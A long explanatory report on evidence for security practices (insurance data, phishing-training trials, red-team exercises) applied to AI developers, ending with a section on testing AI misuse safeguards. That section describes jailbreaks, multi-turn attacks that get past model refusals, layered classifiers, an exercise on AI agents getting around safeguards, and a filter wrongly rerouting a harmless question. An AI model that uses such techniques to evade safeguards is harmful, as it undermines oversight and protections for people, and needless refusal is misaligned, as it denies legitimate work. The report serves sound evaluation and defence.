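Insurers have records of which firms lost money, which academics usually lack. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) combines such records with academic work. It covers 128 results from 18 studies, eleven from industry and seven from universities, that linked security controls to harm at real organisations. The studies' measures differed too much to average the results, so Woods and Seymour looked for controls that repeatedly ranked among the most effective.

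The practice with the most consistent results was reducing the *attack surface*, meaning everything an outsider can reach, such as open network ports and services that nobody needs. Installing security updates quickly came second. In one insurer's data, policyholders with a single unresolved critical flaw were 33 percent more likely to make a claim, and those running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely.

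A company's attack surface depends partly on its size. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues studied companies that host websites and found that the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71 percent of the variation in abuse of its network. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3 percent. Comparing those companies' breach records without adjusting for size would therefore mostly show differences in size.

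In a 2023 report that Woods and Seymour summarise, the insurance broker Marsh linked clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims. Firms that said they *hardened* their systems, by locking down settings and removing what they didn't need, were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. The figure was 2.92 for controlling powerful accounts, 1.76 for security training and 1.56 for filtering email. *Multi-factor authentication*, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, had the lowest figure of the controls, at 1.44.

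That last figure is surprising because studies of individual accounts rank multi-factor authentication among the most effective controls. Microsoft found that it cut the risk of account takeover by 99 percent. One explanation is partial coverage, as in the third row of the table above. A firm can truthfully report using multi-factor authentication when it requires it for email but not for an old server. Marsh's clients may also be large firms that face more capable attackers. Or the figure may be unreliable, because Marsh tested each control separately and didn't allow for the others. A firm that hardens its systems probably does many other things well, and Marsh's method attributes the effects of all of them to hardening.

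Marsh also has a commercial interest, since it earns money by arranging insurance and advising the firms that buy it. Its clients have a reason to answer "yes", because their answers may affect what they pay. Claims also differ from breaches, since a firm can absorb a small loss without making a claim. Woods and Seymour have a commercial interest too, since both are affiliated with Coalition, a company that sells cyber insurance and produced one of the studies they rely on. They note that industry reports don't go through ordinary peer review and often omit details of their methods. They are somewhat reassured that the best-ranked measures are routine work for an IT department rather than products for sale. That is a fair point, although an insurer also benefits when its customers do this work and make fewer claims.

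Woods and Seymour conclude that how a firm implements a control matters more than whether it has the control. Their best example concerns ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Victims with backups were no less likely to pay than victims without them, but 65 percent of victims who could recover their files paid, compared with 84 percent of those who could not. The reviewers admit that this is close to a tautology, but it is useful to assessors, who can ask a company to restore a system from its backups before an attack happens.

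Other data support their conclusion less strongly. Hardening had the largest effect in Marsh's data, and the question about it was broad, asking only whether firms did it at all. So a simple "yes" can sometimes predict claims quite well, perhaps because only firms with a competent IT team know what hardening is. None of the 18 studies was a randomised trial.

### The trials of phishing training

Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many organisations send fake ones to their own employees and immediately show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. This *embedded training* suits a randomised trial because a company can easily show the lesson to only some employees.

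Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) report the most careful trial so far in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups of about 3,950. The trial ran for eight monthly rounds of fake phishing emails in 2023. In four of the groups, employees who clicked got a lesson. Each group's lesson was either a page to read or a set of interactive questions, and was either general or tailored to the email they had clicked on. The fifth group saw only an error message.

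| Fake email | Clicked, untrained group | Clicked, range across the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Reset your Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Problem with your login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Benefits enrolment | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Averaged over the trial's ten emails, about 14 percent of the untrained group and 12 percent of the trained groups clicked, a statistically significant difference of 1.7 percentage points. After controlling for other factors, training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5 percent. But the choice of email affected clicking far more than training did, and 56 percent of employees clicked at least once over the eight months.

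This would do little to hinder an attacker who needs only one employee to click. If the attacker sends an email of average quality to 20 employees who decide independently, the chance of success is 95 percent against untrained staff and 92 percent against trained staff.

The lessons may have failed because few employees completed them. Employees completed only 24 percent of the lessons, and in more than a third of cases (more than half for one type of lesson) they closed the page immediately. Those who had completed an interactive lesson had 19 percent lower odds of clicking on a later email, but this doesn't show that making everyone finish would help. The comparison isn't randomised, because employees chose whether to finish, and those who did may be more careful people. Ho and colleagues reply that careful people would also have finished the reading pages, yet finishing those brought no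 improvement. That is some evidence against the explanation, but completing an interactive lesson meant answering every question, and fewer people did it, so those who did may have been unusually careful.

Earlier trials had found even less benefit from training. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun ran a 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees of one company. Embedded training didn't make employees more resistant to phishing and could even make them more likely to fall for a fake email. A later trial by Lain and other colleagues, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), tested which part of the training helps. According to Ho and colleagues, it found that training brought a small improvement, but employees who got only an email warning of consequences for future failures did just as well. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from reminding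 employees that phishing exists.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a more favourable result, a 52 percent fall in susceptibility to phishing over six to eight months of training. A fall over time is hard to interpret, because an organisation can also produce one by sending less tempting emails. At UC San Diego Health, the most tempting email got 17 times as many clicks as the least tempting. Holidays and staff turnover also affect measured susceptibility. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, it dropped to 3.1 percent in the summer, when many employees left their emails unread, and new employees accounted for about a quarter of successful attacks during periods when they made up less than a tenth of the workforce. Separating the effect of training from these other factors requires a comparison with untrained people who get the same emails in the same month.

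### Why nearly everyone has a practice that does so little

Security training appears in almost every practice inventory, including BSIMM. Regulators and insurers ask for it, and the US health department recommends annual training and monthly fake phishing emails for medium and large healthcare organisations. Assessors can also easily verify that employees have completed it. At UC San Diego Health, an average of 83.7 percent of employees were up to date with their annual course, which is good coverage. But Ho and colleagues found that employees who had taken the course within the past month clicked on fake phishing emails about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier.

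The course was compulsory, so this part of their work is field data, not a trial. The data could fail to show a lasting benefit that everyone shares. But earlier research suggests that people forget such lessons within months. If so, those who had just taken the course should have done better than those who took it longer ago.

Early research also made training look more effective than it is. In laboratory studies, volunteers got better at spotting fake emails after spending several minutes on the lessons, 15 minutes in one case. Those results may well be correct for people who pay attention, and they gave security managers reasonable evidence that the training *could* work (design effectiveness). But at work, most employees closed the training page within seconds.

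Once nearly every organisation has adopted a practice, field data can no longer show much about whether it works, because too few organisations without it are left for comparison. A manager who drops a practice such as staff training also takes a risk, because they will have to explain the decision if a breach follows, and managers aren't blamed for keeping training that makes no difference.

The trials don't show that all training is useless. Ho and colleagues studied one organisation and couldn't rule out that a different method, such as live teaching, would work much better. The untrained group also received fake emails, and the error page may have taught some of them to be suspicious. The researchers counted clicks, although an attacker often needs the victim to enter a password as well. They also didn't measure whether training makes people report suspicious emails faster, which could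 be a serious omission. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports helped their company detect new phishing campaigns quickly, with an acceptable workload. If one employee in 50 reports an email within minutes, the security team may be able to delete it before most of the others open it.

### Applying the results to AI developers

Neither field data nor randomised trials could show whether security practices reduce breaches at the companies that build the most advanced AI models, because there are too few of these companies and the worst attacks are too rare. In the study by Angst and colleagues, about 2 percent of hospitals had a breach in a typical year. To detect a halving of that rate by the usual statistical standards, a trial would need to follow about 2,300 hospitals in each group for a year.

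Suppose researchers studied nine AI developers. Five adopt a new control and four don't, and the control halves the yearly chance of a theft of model weights from 5 percent to 2.5 percent. In any one year, there is a 72 percent chance that none of the nine suffers a theft. Over ten years, the expected totals would be about 1.25 thefts among the five companies with the control and two among the four without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. By then the models, the attackers and probably the control would have changed. The four companies without the control would also have to agree to leave a possible weakness in place for a decade.

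Field data has the same shortage of cases, and detection bias would be worse than in hospitals. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, and a foreign intelligence service has no reason to announce that it has them, so a developer with no known thefts may have excellent defences or poor monitoring.

Some trials are still possible inside a single company, with employees, accounts or servers as the units. A developer that plans to give all its engineers hardware security keys could randomly choose which teams get them first. Until everyone has a key, it could compare how often simulated attackers take over accounts in each group. No one is permanently left without protection, and simulated takeovers are common enough to measure. The company would learn how well the keys protect accounts, but not how much they reduce the chance that its model weights are stolen, because a thief may need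 only one unprotected account, or none.

The results on phishing training probably carry over reasonably well to AI developers. Their engineers may be better than hospital staff at recognising a fake email, but they are also busy and have little wish to read a lesson about it. An assessor should give a company little credit for the training alone. Ho and colleagues suggest that it may be better to invest in technical measures such as hardware keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website.

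Insurance data supports keeping a small attack surface and updating quickly, and there is also a technical reason to expect these practices to help, since nobody can break in over the internet through a service that the company has switched off. Woods and Seymour argue that a correlation backed by this kind of understanding is a reasonable basis for action. The specific numbers are less likely to last. Marsh found fewer claims among firms that fixed serious flaws within seven days, but that limit, which RAND's SL3 list also uses, may already be too slow.

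The effect sizes in these studies are the least safe findings to apply to AI developers. Most insurance claims involve criminals who want money and can move on to an easier victim, while a state that wants one company's model can't. Even multi-factor authentication works less well against determined attackers. Google found that its device-based version stopped 94 percent of attacks that relied on phishing but only 76 percent of targeted attacks, so the share that got through was about four times as high. Those targeted attackers weren't necessarily as capable as the ones an AI developer has to worry about. To find out how well its defences would work against such attackers, a developer needs people with comparable skills to attack them.

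## Exercises that attack an organisation's defences

An attack exercise can be as simple as having someone try to carry a knife past a guard, or it can take months of work inside a company's network. Exercises can produce evidence about events as rare as the theft of model weights, because nobody has to wait for a real theft. US government agencies have published the results of many such exercises, including several at organisations whose documented practices had made them look secure.

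### From objective to retest

Suppose an AI developer hires an outside team to find out whether somebody could steal its weights. A full exercise has seven steps:

1. The company and the testers agree on an *objective*, such as copying a dummy file, as large as the real weights, to a computer outside the company. "Look for weaknesses" would be too vague, because nobody could say afterwards whether the attempt had succeeded.
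2. They set the *rules*: which systems the testers must leave alone, when they have to stop, and which few employees know about the exercise.
3. They choose the *starting access*. The testers may begin with nothing, or with an engineer's laptop and account, which saves time and shows what a dishonest engineer could do.
4. The testers make the *attempt* and record what they did and when.
5. The company compares that record with its own alerts to find out whether the defenders *noticed*, how quickly, and how they reacted.
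6. The company *repairs* the weaknesses, including the same weakness in places the testers didn't reach.
7. The testers *retest*, because a repair can fail or leave another way round.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) followed much of this design in 2022, when a large organisation that runs critical infrastructure asked it for an exercise. According to CISA (2023), trusted contacts inside the organisation named two sensitive systems as targets. During the three-month exercise, CISA's team first tried to reach the targets without alerting anyone, then deliberately did 13 things that the defenders ought to notice, such as sending a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network.

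The deliberate noise makes the result easier to interpret. A hidden intruder may escape detection simply by being very skilled, but if defenders miss one who is trying to attract attention, something is wrong with their monitoring.

### Confidence based on lists and reports

GAO, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office, compared officials' confidence with test results in the US military. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) draws on reports of tests between 2012 and 2017 and on interviews, including with officials from nine weapon programmes. In nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing in those years, testers found flaws that could have stopped the system from doing its job. One two-person team got into a system in an hour and took full control of it in a day.

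Many of the programme officials nevertheless told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cybersecurity assessment. Officials at one defence agency couldn't point to any test results and instead listed the controls they had implemented.

The list may well have been accurate. One of the tested systems restricted what each user could do according to their role, but it didn't encrypt its internal communications, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and gain the administrator's powers. A practice inventory would have correctly recorded the access control as present.

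Some officials whose systems had done badly rejected the results as unrealistic, because the testers had more information and access than an enemy would. The test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that the extra access makes up for the testers' deadlines and limited budgets, which real adversaries don't have. This reply is convincing when the access saves testers work that an attacker could do with more time, but it would be weaker if the access gave them something they could never have obtained themselves, however long they had.

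The GAO study shows that officials' belief in their own systems was poor evidence that those systems were secure. It doesn't establish how vulnerable the weapons in service were. GAO didn't choose the nine programmes at random, and the systems were still in development, so there was time to fix the flaws before anyone used the weapons.

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee processes and stores uranium for US nuclear weapons. Confidence in its security came from written reports. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security in the 2012 fiscal year. On 28 July 2012, three trespassers cut through three fences and defaced the building that holds its highly enriched uranium. This was a real intrusion, not an exercise, but it tested the same defences.

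The US Department of Energy (DOE) investigated within days. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) traces the site's good ratings to self-assessments by the contractors who ran it. The local federal office based its quarterly reports on those self-assessments, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge, based its high ratings on the quarterly reports. The three sets of documents agreed because they all repeated the contractors' claims.

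An Energy Department office outside the site also gave Y-12 a favourable assessment. According to the NNSA, the office found in May 2012 that Y-12's systems had a high probability of detecting intruders. It had looked only at the alarm system, and its finding may have been right, since alarms did go off on the night of the break-in. Much of what went wrong happened after that. Nobody promptly sent a guard to look. One officer silenced an alarm without looking outside, and others heard the trespassers hammering on the wall and took them for maintenance workers. The first officer to arrive told investigators that he didn't notice the trespassers until they walked up to his vehicle and surrendered.

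A camera covering the spot where trespassers broke into Y-12 had been out of service for about six months. Staff tested the equipment, but checked only that each device was sending a signal, not that all its features worked. The inspector general concluded that one broken feature, if it had been working, would probably have revealed the trespassers as soon as they entered the security zone. Nobody could say how long it had been broken.

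### Whether anyone notices

CISA said the organisation in its exercise had a "mature cyber posture", but didn't explain how it judged this. Some of the organisation's defences justified the description. The testers found no easy way in through more than three million internet addresses, and they couldn't crack any of the 610 service account passwords they obtained in scrambled form. They got in by tricking employees instead, and two of the first seven people they wrote to were deceived. The testers then moved between sites and took control of workstations connected to the two sensitive systems they were targeting, but they didn't get into either system. A request for a second proof of identity stopped them at one, and they ran out of time at the other.

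Detection was much worse. Ten of the 13 events designed to be noticed produced no reported reaction. In the other three, defenders isolated a computer, antivirus software removed a file, and four users reported what looked like ransomware. CISA's summary says that the organisation detected nothing during the exercise, which seems to conflict with those three reactions.

The exercise also showed that a significant share of users weren't protected by the smart cards the organisation had introduced for logging in. The testers used those users' accounts throughout.

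The weapon tests help explain how an organisation can have working detectors and still miss an attack. In one test, the intrusion detector correctly identified the testers' activity, but its warning light was always red, so the operators had stopped paying attention to it. In another, the testers briefly shut a system down by rebooting it, and the operators didn't suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. Several systems recorded the testers' activity in logs that nobody read. An AI developer that logs every copy of its weights could have the same problem. An exercise is a good way to find out, because the company knows which log entries somebody should have questioned.

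### Knives, batons and mock explosives

Covert tests of guards are much simpler than network exercises, and investigators can repeat them often enough to count the results. The best-known example is the testing of passenger screeners at US airports. The screeners' formal training is extensive. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) lists 40 hours in the classroom, 60 hours on the job and certification tests before they start, followed by training every year.

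*Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015), an ABC News report, said that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. The government classified the results, and the figure came from officials who had been briefed on them. Roth, the inspector general whose office ran the tests, gave a Senate subcommittee no number but called the results "disappointing and troubling" (*Discussing the Transportation Security Administration’s Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings*, 2015). He said that his auditors had tested eight airports of different sizes, with consistent results, and that the failures involved technology, procedures and human error. ABC reported "dozens" of airports, so the leak probably got at least one detail wrong.

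If 67 of the 70 attempts did get through, bad luck is not a plausible explanation. Even checkpoints that stopped 12 percent of such attempts would have only about a one in 40 chance of catching three or fewer out of 70.

A more recent case concerns the Federal Protective Service, which oversees about 13,000 contract guards at US government buildings. In 2024, its parent department responded to auditors' criticism of that oversight by arguing that "deficient" visits were less than 1 percent of the service's visits to guard posts, according to Government Executive's *Oversight of contract security guards at federal buildings is lacking, OIG says* (2024). Early that year, GAO investigators had tried to take a bag containing a baton, pepper spray or a multi-purpose tool with a knife into 14 federal buildings. GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025) reports that the guards found the item in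 14 of 27 tests.

Twenty-seven tests is a small number, but guards also missed about half of the items in the nearly 500 covert tests that the service itself ran from 2020 to 2023. The department's figure of less than 1 percent could still be accurate, because it counts visits and not weapons. If a visit mainly checks that a guard is at the post with valid certificates, a guard could pass every visit and still miss half of the weapons.

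GAO's next round of tests went worse. In 2025 its investigators carried a banned knife into 30 Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) medical facilities, and GAO reported that staff didn't detect it at any of them. In 25 of 26 further tests, staff didn't confront an investigator who appeared to be drinking alcohol. Government Executive's *VA security personnel aren’t detecting knives or booze* (2026) reports that only two of the 30 buildings had metal detectors, that one was not in use, and that officers did nothing when the other went off.

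### Weaknesses that people already knew about

GAO notes that the VA's results were related to vulnerabilities the department had already identified in its own risk assessments. The VA had documented the danger fairly honestly, but the weaknesses were still there when GAO's investigators arrived.

The weapon testers also found known flaws that had not been fixed. The developers of one system had corrected only one of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment, and the test team used the remaining flaws to take control again. Programme officials said that they had worked out a solution but had not put it in place, and blamed a contractor's error. Another team got in using ten flaws that earlier assessments had described.

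At the airports, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) also ran its own covert tests, and its headquarters sent local security directors recommendations based on the results. GAO found that headquarters neither required the directors to follow the recommendations nor tracked whether they did. Zenko argues in *How Not to Red Team*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, that a test people ignore can be far worse than no test. This seems too strong as a general rule, because an ignored report at least gives a later assessor something to ask about. But the report also lets managers look diligent, and anyone who steals it gets a list of unfixed weaknesses.

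Retests can also show that a large investment achieved very little. Roth told the senators that covert tests of checked baggage screening in 2014 found no improvement since 2009, although the government had spent more than $550 million on it in between.

An assessor should give a company little credit for the number of exercises it has run, since that count is only another entry in a practice inventory. Two consecutive exercise reports are much more useful because the assessor can see how many findings from the first recur in the second.

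### What a failed attack proves

One successful attack is enough to prove, without statistics, that a route existed on that date for someone with the testers' starting access. If the testers fail, the defences may be excellent, or the testers may have been unskilled, short of time or unlucky.

A long run of failed attacks is better evidence than one. Suppose that every attack has the same probability *p* of getting through, and that the attacks are independent of one another. The probability that *n* attacks all fail is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were large, a long run of failures would be very unlikely. The usual convention is to reject any value of *p* that would give the observed run less than a 5 percent chance. The largest value that survives satisfies

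(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Attacks, all of them stopped | Highest plausible chance that an attack gets through |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Twenty stopped attacks are compatible with defences that let through one attack in seven. Even 59 would not be enough against an attacker who can keep trying, because they are compatible with a 5 percent chance of success per attempt. At that rate, if the defenders don't learn from the failures, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A large exercise like CISA's yields only one attempt, or a handful, in three months. At one attempt per exercise, 59 consecutive exercises would take almost 15 years.

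The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of whatever the assessor wants to draw conclusions about. VA guards caught none of 30 knives, so the same formula would put their detection rate at no more than about 10 percent. But GAO says its sample of 30 facilities doesn't support general conclusions, so the 10 percent limit can't be applied to the VA as a whole.

The formula can be badly misleading when attackers choose where to attack. Suppose there are ten routes to a company's model weights. Nine each let through 1 percent of attacks, while the tenth, a forgotten backup server, lets through 90 percent. If testers pick a route at random each time, the average attack has a 9.9 percent chance of success, and there is a 12 percent chance that 20 attacks in a row will fail. If they do, the assessor would report that no more than 14 percent of attacks get through. This would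 be true of attacks on randomly chosen routes, but a thief who looked around first and found the backup server would succeed 90 percent of the time.

If the testers never try the backup server, the company learns nothing about it from a thousand failed attacks on the other routes. The company would need 590 stopped attacks to establish the 5 percent bound for each of the ten routes separately, and even these would cover only the listed routes. A careful inventory helps by adding routes to the list. The Bank of England uses both questionnaires and attack exercises with financial firms.

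Testers can instead look for the weakest route themselves, as a thief would, and this is usually the better exercise. But their attempts are then no longer repeated draws from the same distribution, so the formula doesn't apply. The value of a failed attack depends on how good the testers are at finding weak routes, which has to be judged because it can't be calculated.

### Time, scope, notice and skill

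Exercises have time limits that real attackers don't. Defense Department officials told GAO that most weapon assessments lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system it was testing because outside events cut the test short. A determined adversary could spend months or years. The testers in CISA's exercise had a plan for reaching one of their targets that CISA thought would probably work, and they might have reached it with another few weeks.

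The scope of an exercise can matter even more than the time allowed for it. One weapon system relied on its contractor's corporate network, which the testers weren't allowed to attack. An AI developer that keeps its weights in another company's data centre could easily have the same problem, because it can authorise attacks on its own systems but not on the other company's. If the exercise leaves out the data centre, the developer learns nothing about thefts that would start there.

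People also behave differently when they know about a test. TSA officials said that screeners at forty airports did worse when outside contractors ran the covert tests than when local TSA staff had run them. The contractors may have been harder to catch, but the screeners may also have recognised local testers. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had trouble finding people to play passengers anonymously, and at one small airport it was hard to find anyone the screeners wouldn't recognise. Zenko adds that testers who sympathise with the screeners may give themselves away unintentionally.

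Y-12 had a worse case a month after the break-in, when federal inspectors came to examine its guards. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) describes how an inspector, riding in a guard's patrol vehicle, found a copy of the written test that the guards were due to take the next day. Supervisors had already passed it around with the answers. They said they thought it was a training aid, but its heading identified it as a test, and the investigators didn't find their explanation credible.

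The contractor had the test because the inspectors had asked it to check the questions for accuracy. Federal officials at such sites often didn't know enough about the guards' work to check the questions themselves. AI developers and their assessors will face the same difficulty, since the people who understand a company's systems best are usually the people whose work is being examined. Someone inside the company has to help plan an exercise, but that person shouldn't be on the team that is supposed to detect it.

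The testers' skill limits what a good result can show. Roth's auditors had no special training, which made the checkpoints' failure to stop them more serious, but stopping them would have been little evidence that the checkpoints could stop trained terrorists. The weapon testers generally used simple to moderately advanced methods. A developer that wants to withstand the most capable states (SL5 on RAND's scale) can't show that it would by stopping a team of average consultants.

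Nearly all of these limits make defences look better than they are, with generous starting access the main exception. A bad result from a short, narrow exercise is therefore still strong evidence, and officials are usually wrong to dismiss it because the test was limited. One successful attack is enough to show that a system isn't secure, even if the exercise can't show how many other ways in there are.

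A narrow test is more dangerous when the organisation passes it. Y-12's alarm system did well in May 2012, which gave people another reason to believe that the whole site was secure. The NNSA was still citing the result to the inspector general less than three months later.

### What AI developers have disclosed

AI developers agree that they should run attack exercises. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies building advanced models use penetration testing, red teaming and *compromise assessments*, which are searches for signs that somebody has already broken in. Its members presumably know how their own tests went, but the Forum gives no results. Its brief doesn't say which members have hired outside testers, whether the testers tried to reach the model weights, or how far they got.

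The term "red teaming" adds to the confusion because AI companies also use it for attempts to get harmful answers out of a model. Those exercises test the model's refusals and filters, so a company could publish a detailed report on them without revealing anything about how well it protects the model's weights.

The closest thing to a public result is probably the three-week attack by a METR staff member on some of Anthropic's internal safeguards. But that exercise tested whether AI agents could get around them, so it provides little evidence about theft by an outsider.

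Companies have a good reason to keep full exercise reports secret, since attackers could use the reports as a guide until the flaws are fixed. They could still publish a good deal about the exercises. CISA described its exercise in detail, in coordination with the organisation it had attacked, and withheld the organisation's name to protect it. Anonymity is harder for AI developers, so GAO's approach would suit them better. GAO did not disclose which weapons had which flaws, but it reported how long the testers had, what they achieved and how many old flaws remained.

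For example, a developer could report that an outside team with an ordinary engineer's account spent eight weeks trying and failing to copy a dummy weights file, that the defenders noticed the team on the third day, and that the cloud provider's systems were out of scope. A thief would learn very little from this. Readers who are told only "We conduct regular penetration tests" cannot tell whether the testers spent eight weeks on the research cluster or two days on the company's website.

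The developer would also have to commit, before the exercise, to publishing the outcome. Otherwise it could run ten exercises, report only the one its defenders won, and mislead readers without stating anything false.

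## Tests of safeguards against misuse of AI models

A person who wants to misuse an AI model can usually open an account and ask, without stealing the model or breaking into anything. If the model refuses, they can look for a *jailbreak*, a way of asking that gets past the safeguards. A *universal jailbreak* works across a class of harmful requests, so the person doesn't need a new one for each question. Testers can also look for jailbreaks from an ordinary account, and there are far more published test results for these safeguards than for protection against the theft of weights.

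### What a list of layers leaves out

Developers typically list four layers of protection. They train the model to refuse harmful requests. They add filters, usually smaller AI models called *classifiers*, that scan users' messages and the model's responses and block some of them. They check accounts to decide who can use which version of the model. They also monitor conversations so that staff can close accounts and fix weaknesses.

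In 2025, Anthropic gave a fairly full list of its safeguards against misuse. The list included classifiers, manual vetting of users whom Anthropic exempts from the classifiers, rewards for reporting universal jailbreaks, and several ways of responding quickly to new weaknesses. Anthropic also hired contractors to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks or leaked credentials.

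Testing each layer of safeguards separately does not show how hard it is to defeat them together. Suppose each of three layers, on its own, stops 90 percent of a set of attacks. If the layers fail independently, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. If all three miss the same well-disguised requests, one in ten does. If every attack that gets past one layer is caught by another, none does. The share of attacks that succeed could therefore be anywhere from zero to 10 percent, and measuring it requires attacking the whole system.

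The Frontier Model Forum reports that its members test each safeguard against severe misuse of their models alone, to find where a weakness lies, and in combination, because parts that work alone can fail when a company connects them. They use internal teams, outside attackers, access programmes for researchers, rewards for reported flaws, and exercises that set attackers against defenders. Some developers also try to estimate the remaining risk from the results.

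The Forum acknowledges that individual layers have limits. Training a model to refuse changes its behaviour but not its underlying ability, and a small amount of further training can undo the change. Developers can filter dangerous information out of the training data, but the model may still infer it from harmless material, or a user may supply it. These limits are good reasons to have several layers, but they don't show how well any member's layers work.

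### Four measures

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends reading safety evaluations the way scientists read experiments, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurements support. Tests of misuse safeguards mostly use four measures, which support quite different claims.

| Measure | What testers record | What it estimates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
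| Harmful-answer rate | Share of a fixed set of harmful requests that the model answers | How often the safeguards fail when people ask in that way | Attackers who adapt after a refusal |
| False-refusal rate | Share of harmless requests that the model refuses | The cost to legitimate users | Harmful answers |
| Expert hours | Time that skilled testers need to find a universal jailbreak | The effort needed by attackers with similar skill and access | What happens after somebody finds one |
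| Time to detect and repair | Time from first misuse to detection, then to a working repair | How long an attacker can use a jailbreak | Misuse that nobody detects |

The first two measures should be considered together, since a model that refused everything would never give a harmful answer. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that balances the two. It combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether refusals withstand common ways of getting round them. An assessor should still ask for both rates separately, because a model that refuses too much could get a similar combined score to one that refuses too little.

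A test that counts only refusals can miss cases where safeguards wrongly flag a harmless request. In June 2026, a journalist asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?", and the safety filters sent the question to a less capable model, which answered it (Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*).

A test's result can depend as much on the rule for passing as on the model's answers. Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based group, tested 134 models with 627 requests that a terrorist might make. According to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026), 81 models gave a complete answer and another 51 gave useful advice, leaving only two that provisionally passed.

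These totals suggest that one useful answer was enough to fail. Under that rule, a model that answered one in 1,000 harmful requests would have a 47 percent chance of failing a 627-question test. A model that answered one in 100 would almost certainly fail, just like a model that answered all of them. A strict rule makes sense if a single answer could enable an attack, but a buyer who wants to compare models needs to know how many harmful requests each one answered.

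### Refusal rates and single prompts

In *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026), Anthropic criticised common testing practice and said that a safety evaluation should measure whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. A refusal rate can be a poor substitute for this. A model that refused every question about suicide would score well on refusals but fail a person in crisis who needed support and directions to human help. In cybersecurity, a good model should decline to carry out an attack but still explain how to defend against one.

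The paper's other main criticism is of single-prompt tests, in which the tester asks once and grades the reply. Real users can escalate gradually. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes Anthropic's warning that a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari reports that Anthropic has one AI model play the user and react to the tested model's answers, and that Anthropic fails the tested model if any reply is inappropriate.

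Cisco, which sells security products, had already compared the two kinds of test on 15 models from five developers, using about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks spread over more than 1,400 conversations. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports how many attacks succeeded.

| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
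| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | Not reported | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | About 18% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | Low single digits | Nearly 25% |
| Claude models | Low single digits | 11–16% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | Relatively high | About 8% |

Cisco's results show that an assessor can't run only the cheaper single-prompt test and multiply by a fixed factor to estimate how often attacks in conversation will succeed. From single prompts to conversations, the success rate rose about ninefold for GPT-5.4 and about fourfold for Gemini, but fell for all three Nova models. The order at the top of the ranking is less certain, because each model had only about 95 conversations. If each conversation counts once, the gap between Nova 2 Lite and the Claude models could be due to chance. The ranking is also out of date, because most of these developers have since released newer models.

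These figures from Cisco support Anthropic's argument, and Cisco has no obvious reason to help Anthropic. Anthropic does have an interest in the matter, since its models did comparatively well in Cisco's conversations.

When testers grade whole conversations, longer ones give a model more chances to fail. If each reply has a 1 percent chance of being inappropriate, a five-reply conversation has a 5 percent chance of failing and a 20-reply conversation has an 18 percent chance. Conversation failure rates from two developers are therefore comparable only if their test conversations were similar in length. A simulated user also behaves differently each time, so testers need many runs to get a stable result.

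All of these rates also depend on the grader. Developers increasingly use AI models to grade answers, and Anthropic warns that such a grader may miss harmful information or give higher scores to longer answers or to models from its own developer. It might pass an answer because of a warning, even though harmful instructions follow. Anthropic recommends checking AI graders against human experts. It also recommends using fresh test questions, because a model may recognise questions that were in its training data.

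### The trials of Anthropic's classifiers

Trials with skilled testers avoid many of these problems because the testers can adapt their attacks as much as they like. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early large trial of filters that Anthropic had trained from a written set of rules about what to block. Anthropic paid testers to look for universal jailbreaks, and they spent thousands of hours searching.

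The grader decided whether an attack had succeeded by checking whether the model's answer covered at least a set number of the topics that a comprehensive answer would cover. The grader also considered whether the answer showed technical understanding and offered concrete steps. An incomplete answer could still count as a success if it made significant progress.

The number of hours testers need to find a jailbreak depends on how complete an answer must be to count as a success. If a vague overview is enough, they will find a jailbreak quickly, although it may be of little use to a terrorist. If the answer must be nearly complete, the test will count attacks as blocked even when they gave away most of what a terrorist would want. A reader who sees only "thousands of hours" can't tell how strict the grading was.

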